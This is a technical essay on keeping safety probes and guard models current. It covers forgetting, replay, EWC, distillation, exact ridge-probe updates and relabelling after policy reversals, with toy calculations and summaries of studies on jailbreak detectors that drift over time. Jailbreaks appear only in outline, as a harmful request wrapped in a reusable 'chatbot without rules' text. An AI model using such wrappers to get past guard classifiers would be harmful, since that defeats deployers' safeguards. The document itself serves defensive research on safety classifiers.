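Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first reflects how technical a request is, and the second reflects how much the user wants to hurt someone. The developers first train the probe on requests about weapons. Unacceptable requests ask how to build a weapon and have the hidden state (2, 1). Acceptable ones ask for things like a poem about a cannon and have the hidden state (−2, −1). Training gives the weights w = (2, 1) with no bias, and the probe flags any request whose weighted sum is above 0. An unacceptable request gets 4 + 1 = 5, and an acceptable one gets −4 − 1 = −5.

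Later the developers train the same probe only on scams. The unacceptable requests, at (−2, 1), are for chatty messages to a victim. The acceptable ones, at (2, −1), are technical questions about spam filters. The old weights give an unacceptable scam request a score of −4 + 1 = −3, so the probe misses it. Each training step adds a small multiple of (−2, 1) to w, so w moves along the line (2, 1) + k(−2, 1) as k grows.

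| k | w | Total for an unacceptable weapons request | Total for an unacceptable scam request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 5 | −3 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (−2, 3) | −1 | 7 |

At k = 1, the probe's output doesn't depend on how technical a request is, and it classifies requests on both subjects correctly. With a step size of 0.1, it reaches this point in about 24 steps. But the loss on the scam examples is still falling, so training continues. After a little over 400 steps, the probe gets every weapons request wrong, missing the instructions and flagging the poem. The developers could not tell from the scam data that they should have stopped earlier.

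The damage occurs because the two subjects overlap. If unacceptable scam requests had been at (−1, 2), at right angles to (2, 1), training on them would not have changed the weapons totals.

### Measuring the loss

To measure forgetting, developers test the probe on every earlier task after each round of training. If a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after round i, then forgetting on task j after round T is

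f(j) = max a(i, j) − a(T, j)

where the maximum covers all the rounds before T. The toy probe went from 100% to 0% on weapons, so it forgot 100 percentage points.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a related measure called backward transfer, which is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy just after training on it. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on weapons after the weapons round, 94% after a round on scams and 85% after a third round. Forgetting is 9 points (94 − 85) and backward transfer is −5 (85 − 90). For a safety probe, recall at a fixed false-positive rate would be more useful than accuracy, and the deployer should calculate it for each harm category because an average can hide a large drop in a small category.

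Both measures work only if the old test labels are still right. A probe that correctly stops applying an abandoned rule would appear to have forgotten it. The same paper warns of the opposite failure in language models, "catastrophic memorizing", in which a model keeps outdated facts.

### Four ways to protect earlier training

Replay mixes stored examples into the new training data. In the toy case, the weapons examples push w towards (2, 1) while the scam examples push it towards (−2, 1). Once the total pushes from the two sets are equal, they cancel on the first weight, and training only increases the second, which works for both subjects. But replay also preserves outdated labels, as the cannabis example showed.

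Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps no examples. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here w* holds the old weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the old predictions are to weight i. For a probe with a sigmoid, Fᵢ is the average of p(1 − p)hᵢ² over the old examples. In the toy case, p(1 − p) is 0.0066 and the squared features are 4 and 1, so the penalty for changing the first weight is four times as strong as for the second. The probe therefore learns about scams mostly by raising the second weight. The best solution moves w in the direction (−1, 2), which keeps the weapons total at exactly 5.

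That perfect result is a coincidence of the numbers in the example. If unacceptable scam requests were at (−2, 0.5), the weapons total would fall by 0.4 for every 1 that the scam total rose, compared with 0.82 without the penalty. It would still fall because EWC treats each weight separately, while the weapons total depends on the combination 2w₁ + w₂. The Fisher values are also small when the old probe was confident, so developers may need a large λ, but if λ is too large, the probe can't learn the new task.

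Distillation trains the new probe to agree with the old one. The developers keep a copy of the old weights and add a penalty for the squared difference between the two probes' totals on the same input. If they apply the penalty only to the scam examples, it pulls the totals back towards −3, which is the mistake they want to fix. The penalty might stop training near k = 1, but w still moves along the same line, so a weak penalty lets the probe forget weapons and a strong one stops it learning about scams. Applying the penalty to a broad sample of unlabelled requests would work better, because some of them would resemble the weapons examples. But the new probe would also copy the old one's errors on those requests.

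Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would harm the old task. In a version called A-GEM, the developers store some old examples and calculate the update that each set of examples would make. If the two updates conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, they subtract the conflicting part from the new one:

u_new − [(u_new·u_old)/|u_old|²] u_old

For the toy probe, u_new points along (−2, 1) and u_old along (2, 1). Their dot product is −3 and |u_old|² is 5, so the corrected update is (−2, 1) + 0.6 × (2, 1) = (−0.8, 1.6). This leaves the weapons total unchanged and raises the scam total by 3.2 instead of 5. Protecting many old tasks at once may leave few directions in which the probe can still learn.

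### Comparing the methods on a model's refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared these methods on a related problem that doesn't involve a probe, in which a language model stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B to handle harmful and harmless requests properly, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples as a customer might, replacing some of them with harmful exchanges in some runs. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answered harmfully, averaged over three benchmarks, when the customer's data consisted of maths problems.

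| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | – | – | – |
| Distillation | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 16.6% | – | – |
| Replay with stored outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Dark experience replay (DER) stores the old model's raw output for each example and trains the new model to reproduce it. A deployer could apply this to a probe by storing the old probe's total next to each hidden state. DER needed few stored examples. When 10% of the data was harmful, it allowed 2.3% of harmful requests with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50.

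DER also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that sounded alarming. After training on data that was 10% harmful, it refused 14.4% of them, versus 3.0% with distillation and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. A probe trained with DER might likewise have a higher false-positive rate, which a test on only old harmful prompts would miss.

DER helped the model retain its earlier training, which was correct, when harmful data contradicted it. After a norm change, the new labels would be correct, so DER could make it harder for a probe to learn them.

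EWC also did badly in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming. A combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 52.1 with EWC. Mixing in 10% safety data, a simple form of replay, gave 64.8. The paper's own method, also called SafeAnchor, scored 85.2. It projects updates away from the directions in weight space that matter most for safety, penalises changes to the model's output on safety examples, and adds a round of replay if the refusal rate drops too far. It needed that extra replay in only 3 of 15 rounds, so it relied mainly on the other two parts.

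A language model has far too many weights for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to track how each pair interacts, but a linear probe has few enough that developers can track every pair.

### An exact solution for a ridge probe

A ridge-regression probe uses squared error instead of cross-entropy and has no sigmoid. It chooses w to minimise

Σ(w·h − y)² + λ|w|²

where the second term discourages large weights. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

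(λI + Σhhᵀ)w = Σhy

The matrix hhᵀ contains the product of every pair of numbers in h, and I is the identity matrix. If the developers store

A = λI + Σhhᵀ and b = Σhy

they can calculate the best weights as w = A⁻¹b. (Here b is a vector and not the bias, which they can include by adding a 1 to the end of every hidden state.)

A and b are running sums. When a new labelled example arrives, the developers add hhᵀ to A and hy to b, solve for w again, and can then delete the example. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so apart from rounding errors the weights are the same as if the developers had trained on all the examples at once. *SPARCL* (2026) uses two such sums to train image classifiers. *AL-GNN* (2025), which applies the method to data about networks, proves that the method matches joint training as long as the layers that produce the features stay fixed, as they do in a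 frozen backbone.

In the toy example, y is 1 for unacceptable requests and −1 for acceptable ones, and λ = 1. After the two weapons examples, A has rows (9, 4) and (4, 3), b is (4, 2), and w is about (0.36, 0.18). The two scam examples add (8, −4) and (−4, 2) to the rows of A, and (−4, 2) to b. Now A has rows (17, 0) and (0, 5), b is (0, 4), and w is (0, 0.8). Unacceptable requests on both subjects get a total of 0.8, and acceptable ones get −0.8.

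The update loses no information about the old examples' squared error because that error, including the λ term, equals a constant plus (w − w*)ᵀA(w − w*), where w* is the old solution. The second term penalizes moving away from the old weights, as EWC does, but it includes every interaction between pairs of weights, while EWC keeps only the diagonal of such a matrix.

For hidden states with 4,096 numbers, A has 4,096² entries, or about 16.8 million. At four bytes each, they take up 67 megabytes, whether the probe is trained on a thousand examples or a billion. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough. Solving for w takes roughly 23 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

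The exact solution is only the best ridge probe, and a linear model may be too simple to separate the classes. Squared error also penalizes totals that overshoot the label, so some very obvious cases can pull the boundary out of place. With a label of 1, for example, a total of 3 has the same loss as a total of −1. One remedy for underfitting, described in *AnaCP* (2025), is to pass the features through a fixed random layer with many more outputs, which tends to make the classes easier to separate. But the size of A grows with the square of the number of features, so 16,384 features would need about 268 million entries. *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (Voss, 2026) stores a compressed version of A. On five image benchmarks, this came within 0.09 points of the full version's accuracy while cutting storage by 90.7%.

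A backbone update is a more serious problem. A and b were computed from the old backbone's hidden states, so they don't fit the new one. The deployer can recalculate both sums by running the original texts through the new backbone, but only if it kept the texts and their labels. If it deleted the texts after each update, it also can't remove a mislabeled example from the sums unless it saved that example's hidden state.

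### When is refitting enough?

A deployer that kept the texts and labels could refit the probe on them and would not need the running sums. It would have to run each text through a given backbone only once, because it could store the hidden states. A million hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits, take about 8 gigabytes, and fitting a linear probe to them takes little compute compared with running the chatbot. The deployer could also use logistic regression or any other kind of probe.

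An older benchmark also supports training on all tasks together. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning* (2024), Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues assembled 84 tasks from sources such as Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia, each to detect one kind of content, such as sexism, personal attacks or toxicity. They trained a small language model on the larger datasets in order of publication. The table compares the model's average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) just after it learned each task with its average at the end of training.

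| Training | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 0.878 | 0.617 |
| One task after another, with EWC | 0.881 | 0.676 |
| One task after another, with BiHNet-Reg | 0.882 | 0.792 |
| All tasks together | – | 0.834 |

All the sequential methods learned new tasks about equally well, so the differences in their final scores come from how much they forgot. BiHNet-Reg uses a second network to generate some of the classifier's weights from a summary of the task, and penalises changes to the weights generated for earlier tasks. It still scored lower than joint training, which uses all the tasks together, and a simpler design trained jointly scored higher still, at 0.873.

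On new tasks with only 16 training examples, BiHNet-Reg had an average AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.772 for the model without protection against forgetting and 0.796 for the same design trained on all tasks together. Omrani and colleagues report gains of up to 17% and 4% AUC over "static approaches". These are differences of 0.174 and 0.047 from the unprotected model, which did train on each new task, so they don't measure the benefit of updating a classifier that would otherwise stay fixed. The order of the tasks follows research on harmful content, not a change in norms. The model also received a summary of each task, so it never had to give a single label when two datasets defined abuse differently.

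A deployer might be unable to refit because it can't keep the data, for example if its privacy policy says it deletes conversations after 90 days. It could add each labelled request to A and b before the deadline and keep only the sums. *SPARCL* recommends this kind of method for privacy-sensitive uses, but sums aren't automatically anonymous. After a single unacceptable example with y = 1, b equals that example's hidden state. The deployer could also have a language model write artificial requests that resemble the deleted ones, and keep those as long as it likes. It could run these requests through a new backbone, which is impossible with the sums.

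### When labels are scarce

Refitting doesn't help much if the deployer has few new labels. *LiSA* (2026) describes a common situation in which failures are rare and feedback comes as occasional user reports. Twenty new examples added to 11,000 old ones make up less than 0.2% of the data, so the probe may hardly change. The deployer can give each new example a weight of 50, so together they count as 1,000. In a ridge probe, this means multiplying each new example's hhᵀ and hy by 50 before adding them to the running sums. However, a wrong label among the 20 would also count 50 times.

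Another option is to let the classifier label its own training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. Each jailbreak combines a harmful request with a reusable text, such as an instruction to act as a chatbot without rules. The harmless prompts came from real conversations, and most of the jailbreaks came from an archived website. The team used changes in users' votes to simulate how often each jailbreak would have appeared on a given day.

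The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data. When they left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They then retrained it every week on all the data so far, using either the true labels or labels from the previous week's detector. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Never retrained | Retrained on true labels | Retrained on its own labels |
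|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, all fine-tuned | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, all fine-tuned | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Classification head on a frozen Llama 3B | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

The last detector is the closest to a safety probe. When retrained on true labels, it missed only 0.1% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the fully fine-tuned model. Retraining it on its own labels gave slightly worse results than not retraining it. The drop was less than one point in a single run, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that a probe could replace human labels with its own. Self-labelling works only if the current detector is right about most of the new attacks, and the frozen detector was less accurate to begin with.

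Starting with less data also weakened self-labelling. When the fully fine-tuned detector began with one week of true labels instead of a month, recall was 97.5% with self-labelling and 98.0% with no retraining. Keeping only the half of the data the detector was least certain about, which it is most likely to have mislabelled, also did slightly worse than no retraining, at 97.8%.

The high scores partly reflect repetition, since 3,000 of the jailbreaks use only 76 different reusable texts. The self-trained detector caught 9% and 12% of two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that weren't in the data. A second system caught 40% and 59%. It takes a suspicious prompt, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether a language model answers them. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could use it to find new attacks and add them to the training data.

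Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label of a prompt never changes, so their experiment tests a shift in inputs. After a norm change, a detector trained on its own labels would keep enforcing the old rule. Their detector also always kept its old data, so the experiment tests retraining rather than methods that prevent forgetting. They note that the growing dataset could make retraining expensive over several years. This is a smaller concern for a linear probe than for a guard model.

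### When the classifier is larger than a probe

Every weight in a guard model can change during training, so developers can't reuse stored hidden states and have to run the whole network again on each example. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) argues that full retraining for each new threat costs too much, while updating shared weights makes the model forget. It proposes training a separate model for each new threat, leaving the existing models unchanged, and updating only the router that assigns each request to a model. If the router picks the wrong model, the one trained for that threat won't check the request.

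A deployer could similarly use a separate probe for each harm category and flag a request if any probe flags it. Adding a scam probe then can't affect the weights of the weapons probe. But more probes can produce more false alarms. If ten probes each independently flag 1% of acceptable requests, together they flag about 9.6%, so each needs a stricter threshold.

Other researchers update the guard model itself. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds a guard from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. The guard measures how far a prompt's internal vector is from the vectors of its training data, treats distant prompts as possible new jailbreaks, and trains small LoRA matrices on them. For each of ten kinds of jailbreak, the team trained it on about 50 prompts and tested it on 50 others. It typically reached its best detection rate after two updates, and afterwards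 its F1 on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts was about 85%.

The team's experiments don't show whether a model can still detect earlier kinds of jailbreak after learning new ones. In the main experiment, the team went back to the original model before training on each new kind. In another, they trained one model on all ten kinds in turn, and it detected between 86% and 100% of each kind. They conclude that it remembered the earlier attacks, but they tested each kind just after training on it. Measuring forgetting would require testing the model on all ten kinds at the end.

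All the jailbreaks in the updates were unsafe, so a model could do well on them by learning to flag everything. This may not be apparent from the F1 score, because the ordinary test set had 640 unsafe prompts and only 314 safe ones. A model that flagged all of them would have an F1 of 1,280/1,594, or about 80%, on the unsafe class. Full fine-tuning, the alternative to LoRA that the team tried, caught every jailbreak and also had an F1 of 80% on the ordinary prompts. LoRA's 85% is better, but a false-positive rate would show more directly how often each model flags safe prompts.

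Harmless training examples are one way to prevent this. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for updating a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model at Sangfor, a security company that employs some of the team. When staff confirm a new kind of failure, language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. All the harmless examples are on the same subject as the new category. If the category is help with gambling, for example, they could include advice on how to stop gambling. The system then adjusts the mix to focus on the kind of mistake the current model makes.

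Over six rounds, the guard model learned three new jailbreak techniques and three categories it had not covered before. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Ming and colleagues report that the model kept its general ability to screen requests. They also note that AdaptiveGuard's trigger may never react to a harmful request that looks like ordinary text. Their own system groups requests whose meaning is far from anything in the training data and sends groups of at least 30 to human reviewers, who decide whether each group is a new kind of harm or only a new topic.

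## What should happen to old labels when the norm reverses?

The deployer should relabel or delete the stored examples that the new rule covers, and keep training on the rest. By default, the methods described so far for preventing forgetting protect whatever the probe learned earlier, including a rule the deployer has since abandoned. Correcting the labels is easy if the deployer kept the original requests and recorded why it allowed or forbade each one. Without those records, an exact correction may be impossible.

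### Sixty new examples against 400 old ones

Suppose a deployer has 10,000 stored examples, and 400 of them are requests to undress someone in a picture, which the deployer used to allow and now forbids. Reviewers have labelled 60 recent requests of this kind as unacceptable. (All the numbers are invented.) The deployer adds the 60 to the store and refits the probe. As with the cannabis question earlier, a probe that can't tell the old requests from the new ones learns the share labelled unacceptable, which is 60/460, or 13%. That is below a threshold of 0.5, so the probe keeps allowing all such requests.

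Waiting for more labels is slow, because at 60 a month the new labels would not outnumber the 400 old ones until the seventh month. Keeping more old examples makes the problem worse. With 4,000 of them instead of 400, the estimate would be 1.5%. Ashrafee and colleagues saw a similar effect in image classifiers whose inputs had changed, where larger stores of old examples increased the damage.

Many replay systems keep a fixed-size store and overwrite old examples at random, which barely helps here. If each of the 60 new examples replaced a random one of the 10,000, they would remove only two or three of the 400.

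The other methods preserve the old rule in different ways. With distillation, the deployer trains on the old probe's stored outputs along with the new labels. If the old probe gave each of these 400 requests a probability of 0.02 and the 60 new labels are all 1, the estimate that minimizes cross-entropy loss is (400 × 0.02 + 60)/460, or about 15%. Correcting the 400 old labels wouldn't change this estimate if the stored outputs stayed the same.

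Elastic weight consolidation keeps the probe close to weights that the developers fitted when the category was allowed. It has no stored labels to correct, so the deployer would have to recompute the old weights and the penalty without the outdated examples. With gradient projection, if the only stored examples were the 400 outdated ones and their hidden states matched those of the new examples, the old and new updates would point in exactly opposite directions and the method would cancel the new update completely.

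Replay is easier to correct than penalties on weight changes. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports that strong penalties limited later learning, while replay constrained performance on the stored examples without holding the weights in place. *Continual Learning* (2020) points out that replay lets a model reinterpret old data using current knowledge, and that developers can make the model forget something by no longer replaying it.

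Distillation can also damage knowledge that should have stayed the same. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, researchers updated the language model Qwen3-8B on three successive sets of 500 facts that had changed on Wikipedia. When distilled from its previous version, the model learned the changes poorly, and its F1 on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A linear probe is much simpler than a language model, so its loss may be larger or smaller.

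A safeguard against bad updates can also block a good one. *SHIFT-JEV* accepts an update only if accuracy on stored examples from earlier conditions falls by at most 5 percentage points. A probe that correctly applied the new rule would disagree with 400 of the 10,000 old labels, which would use up 4 of those 5 points even if the probe had forgotten nothing.

### Delete, relabel or discount?

The table compares the main remedies on the same numbers. It assumes that the 400 requests are spread evenly through the store's history.

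| Treatment of the old examples | Old requests in the category still labelled acceptable | Share labelled unacceptable | Other old examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 400 | 13% | 9,600 |
| Delete the 400 | 0 | 100% | 9,600 |
| Relabel the 400 | 0 | 100% | 9,600 |
| Keep only the newest 1,500 | 60 | 50% | 1,440 |
| Give them all a weight of 0.15 | 400, counting as 60 | 50% | 9,600, counting as 1,440 |

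Deleting the 400 is quick and needs no new judgments, but it leaves the probe with only 60 examples of the category. If those 60 use similar wording, the probe may miss requests phrased differently. Relabelling keeps the variety of all 460. After a pure change of norm, old requests still look like current ones, so Ashrafee and colleagues' objection to relabelling doesn't apply. They argue that relabelling may not help when the inputs themselves have changed, because the old examples no longer resemble current ones. Their method replaces a class's outdated examples with a few new ones, and it matched the accuracy of retraining on a full new set.

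A sliding window keeps only the most recent examples. To get the share labelled unacceptable above 50%, the deployer would have to discard more than 8,500 of the 10,000 old examples, nearly all of them correctly labelled. The loss would matter most for rare categories. If the store had 50 requests about nerve agents, only seven or eight would remain.

Down-weighting keeps every old example but gives each one a weight v below 1. The share labelled unacceptable becomes

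60/(60 + 400v)

The new examples make up more than half of the total weight only if v, the weight on each old example, is below 0.15. At 0.15, the 9,600 old examples count as 1,440. For the new examples to reach 90%, v would have to be about 0.017, and the old examples would count as only 160. This is gentler than discarding most of the old examples, because they keep the same influence relative to one another. But at a weight of 0.15, one new example counts as much as nearly seven old ones, so a mistake in its label also has nearly seven times the influence. The penalty on large probe weights also becomes stronger relative to the old data.

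Windows and uniform down-weighting are crude here because the deployer knows which category changed. It can lower the weight of only the 400 examples in that category and leave the other 9,600 untouched, perhaps as a temporary measure while reviewers relabel the 400. The two cruder methods make more sense when the deployer suspects that norms have changed but doesn't know where.

A deployer with the budget for 400 more labels could spend it on the old requests or on new ones. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, compared these options for image classifiers whose labels became more specific. In one test, the classes went from 123 biological orders to 810 species. Labelling new images worked better than relabelling the same number of old ones, because the old labels were still true and still usable. When they also had the model guess the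 species in the old images and checked its guesses against the known orders, accuracy reached 84.3%, compared with 84.5% from training with correct species labels on all the images.

After a reversal, the old labels are false and can't help in this way. If the deployer labelled 400 new requests and kept the old labels, only 460 of 860 examples (53%) would be labelled unacceptable. The deployer could still follow Lin and colleagues' advice to label new data, as long as it also deleted the 400 old examples or had a model relabel them.

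### Experiments with reversed labels

Few continual learning studies reverse labels, as *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) notes. The most direct test, in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, uses images, not safety data.

The researchers simulated a user who likes some classes of image and dislikes others. A small neural network learned to predict the user's preference from the features of a pretrained image model. The classes arrived one at a time, in 30 batches. In ten of those batches, a class the network had already learned came back with the opposite label. The table gives average accuracy relative to a network retrained after every batch, for two of the five datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 contains photos of animals and vehicles.

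| Method | MNIST, no reversals | MNIST, reversals | CIFAR10, no reversals | CIFAR10, reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Replay, keeping early examples | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Replay, favouring new examples | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Replay from clusters of similar examples | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Clusters that can switch labels | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

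Guessing would give about 0.5, so with reversals, keeping early examples was hardly better than no replay. Favouring new examples helped the network adapt, but it then forgot older classes, as it did with the sliding window.

The last method, a reactive subspace buffer, groups stored examples with similar features and records the labels of recent examples that fall near each group. When enough of these labels contradict the group's label, the method switches the label and updates the group with the recent examples. It can also split a group whose recent labels are mixed. With reversals, it scored between 0.92 and 0.99 across all five datasets.

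In the example of the 400 requests, the 60 new ones would land in or near the same group. If the method tracked the last 100 labels there, 60 would be new, and the group could switch. A deployer might not want the switch to be automatic, since 60 mistaken or malicious labels would have the same effect. It would be safer to have the method report groups with contradictory labels to whoever is responsible for the policy.

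No published experiment seems to have retrained a safety probe on reversed labels, though some work on guard models comes close. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers withheld a random 10% of the safety rules from the first stage of training and introduced them later. But these rules were added to the existing ones, and the developers had also withheld the associated data, so the model had no earlier labels for that data to unlearn. The image results suggest that a probe would need its stored labels corrected, but they don't show how accurate it would be afterwards.

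### An exact correction for a ridge probe

A deployer using a ridge probe can reverse a whole category without the original examples, if it planned ahead. It already keeps the running sums A = λI + Σhhᵀ and b = Σhy, with y = 1 for unacceptable requests and −1 for acceptable ones. Suppose it also stored the part of b that came from each category:

b_c = Σhy, summed over the examples in category c

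When every label in the category changes sign, its contribution goes from b_c to −b_c. The corrected sum is therefore

b − b_c + (−b_c) = b − 2b_c

A contains no labels, so it doesn't change. Solving for w again gives the same weights as relabelling every example in the category and refitting.

To check this on the running example, suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for these picture requests and 0 for everything else. We ignore the other numbers and set λ = 1. The 400 old examples contribute −400 to b and the 60 new ones contribute 60, so b is −340, A is 461, and w is −340/461, or about −0.74. The probe still allows the requests. The stored b_c is −400, and subtracting it twice gives a corrected b of −340 + 800 = 460, which raises w to almost 1.

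The sum b_c must exclude the 60 new examples, whose labels are already right. It must also exclude requests in the category that the deployer already forbade for another reason, such as those involving children, or the correction would mark them as acceptable. The deployer therefore needs a separate sum for each combination of category, old label and policy version. For Llama-3.1-8B, each sum is a list of about 4,100 numbers and takes up only 16 kilobytes.

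The correction follows from research on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, prove that adding and subtracting such sums gives the same weights as retraining. On four benchmarks, the results agreed to within a relative error of 10⁻⁹. They tested additions and deletions, but relabelling an example is the same as deleting it and adding it back with a new label, so the hhᵀ terms cancel and leave −2hy.

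Deleting a category takes more storage than reversing its labels. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) describes deleting an example from a ridge model by subtracting its contribution from both sums. To delete a whole category without keeping its examples, the deployer would need to store that category's share of A, which takes up to 67 megabytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for reversal.

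### When only some of the labels change

Suppose the deployer follows the EU's ban more narrowly, forbidding requests to undress real people but still allowing the same requests for cartoon characters. If 100 of the 400 old examples are about cartoons, only 300 labels should change. The stored b_c adds all 400 together, so it doesn't show how much each kind of request contributed.

Suppose a store holds three acceptable requests, and each hidden state is a single number that reflects how realistic the picture is. In one store the numbers are 1, 5 and 6, and in another they are 2, 3 and 7. Both sets sum to 12 and their squares sum to 62, so the two stores have the same A and b. A new rule then forbids requests with a number above 4. In the first store, two labels change from −1 to +1, and b goes from −12 to −1 + 5 + 6 = 10. In the second, only one label changes, and b goes to −2 − 3 + 7 =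 2. A deployer who has only the sums can't tell which new b is correct.

The trained weights contain even less information than the sums. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show that when a developer has only the trained model and the examples to delete, different datasets can produce the same model yet need different models after the same deletion. One case is a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. Its boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, so after a deletion the model may contain no trace of the examples that should now determine the boundary. For this classifier, they prove that no useful method can guarantee a result close to retraining for every dataset and deletion.

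A partial reversal requires the original examples, because a reviewer has to read a request to see whether it is about a cartoon and can't tell from the hidden state alone. Finer categories would help only if the deployer had guessed which requests the new norm would treat differently. Once reviewers have identified the 300 requests, the deployer can recompute their hidden states, multiply each by its old label, and subtract twice the sum of these products from b.

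A probe trained with logistic regression has no equivalent running sums. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas that correct a trained model after some of its labels change, with guarantees for a class of loss functions that includes logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. These formulas are most useful for models that take a lot of compute to retrain, which a linear probe does not.

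### Recording why each example has its label

Finding the examples to relabel is much easier if each one is stored with the reason for its label and the version of the written policy it was based on. Suppose a deployer relaxes its rule on growing cannabis, and its stored examples include two requests labeled as forbidden, one asking how to grow a plant at home and the other asking how to grow cannabis and sell it to schoolchildren. The first label should change if the cannabis rule was the only reason recorded for it, but the second should stay if a rule on harm to children was also recorded.

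Reasons are less helpful for a new prohibition. The deployer probably allowed the 400 picture requests because no rule forbade them, so there was no rule to cite. To find those requests, the deployer would need a subject tag on each one or a search through the text.

Some systems already keep records like these. *SafeVision* (2025), a safety classifier for images, gives its dataset, policy and model matching version numbers. *CAMR* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores identity and version details with the facts used to train a language model. If a stored fact merely conflicts with a new one, the system leaves it out of replay for that update. It permanently retires a fact only when a trusted source explicitly replaces it, and even then keeps it in an archive. A deployer could treat labels the same way, so that one annotator's disagreement wouldn't retire a rule.

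CAMR's results don't show how much the version details help. In a test with 36,000 updates, a tenth of which replaced older facts, CAMR gave the current answer 99.33% of the time, but so did ordinary random replay. CAMR scored 1.25 percentage points higher on reworded questions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the system with only the filter for outdated facts removed.

### Relabelling with a language model

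A language model can do much of the relabelling by comparing each stored request with the new policy. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for text and images, uses a similar step to build training data. Its developers recompute each label under the current rule, and if the new label doesn't match the old one, they discard the example or revise the rule.

The language model may have the same problem as the probe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that existing image guard models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy. A language model that has learned to treat a subject as dangerous could likewise keep labelling it unacceptable after the rule is relaxed. The deployer should test it on requests whose labels differ under the old and new rules, because correct labels on other requests are weak evidence that it is following the new rule.

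If the model mislabels 5% of the 400 requests, 20 will keep the wrong label, and the share labelled unacceptable will be 440/460, or 96%, which is probably good enough. But the deployer may also want to search the other 9,600 examples for requests that the new rule covers but that are filed under another subject. If the model wrongly changes 1% of those labels, it adds 96 errors, perhaps more than the requests it correctly finds. People should therefore review all the proposed changes outside the category and a sample of those inside it. If reviewers check 50 random labels and agree with all of them, the error rate is probably below 6%.

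### If the deployer changes its mind again

A deployer might lift its ban on these picture requests a year later. If it had deleted the 400 old examples, it would have only the examples it collected during the ban, all with the wrong label. If it had relabelled the old examples and kept their earlier labels, it could restore those labels and relabel only the newer examples. With the ridge probe, it would subtract twice the category's current sum, which is 460 in the running example. This gives b = −460, and the probe again classifies the requests as allowed.

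*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this problem. In one video game, the direction of a control reversed at the start of a level and again at the next. In three attempts by Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, the agent's scripts still used the old direction in the first reversed level. In two of these attempts, the agent then rewrote its script to take the direction as a setting each time. In the third, it only overwrote the stored value, so the script was wrong again at the next level.

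If a label is stored for each policy version, the deployer can choose a version and the training program selects the matching labels. This works only if the old rule returns unchanged. If the deployer lifts the ban only for people who upload pictures of themselves, the labels from before the ban are too permissive and those from during it are too strict. Reviewers would have to reread the original requests, and they still couldn't clearly label any that don't show whose picture it was.

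## Can a safety classifier follow a new rule without being retrained?

A deployer can change a safety classifier's decisions without retraining a large model. The deployer can train a small probe to overrule the classifier's likely mistakes, turn users' complaints into written rules, or use a language model that takes the deployer's policy as part of its input. Only the language model can apply a new rule without new examples, but it needs far more computation per request than a probe and often misapplies rules that have exceptions.

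### Overruling likely mistakes

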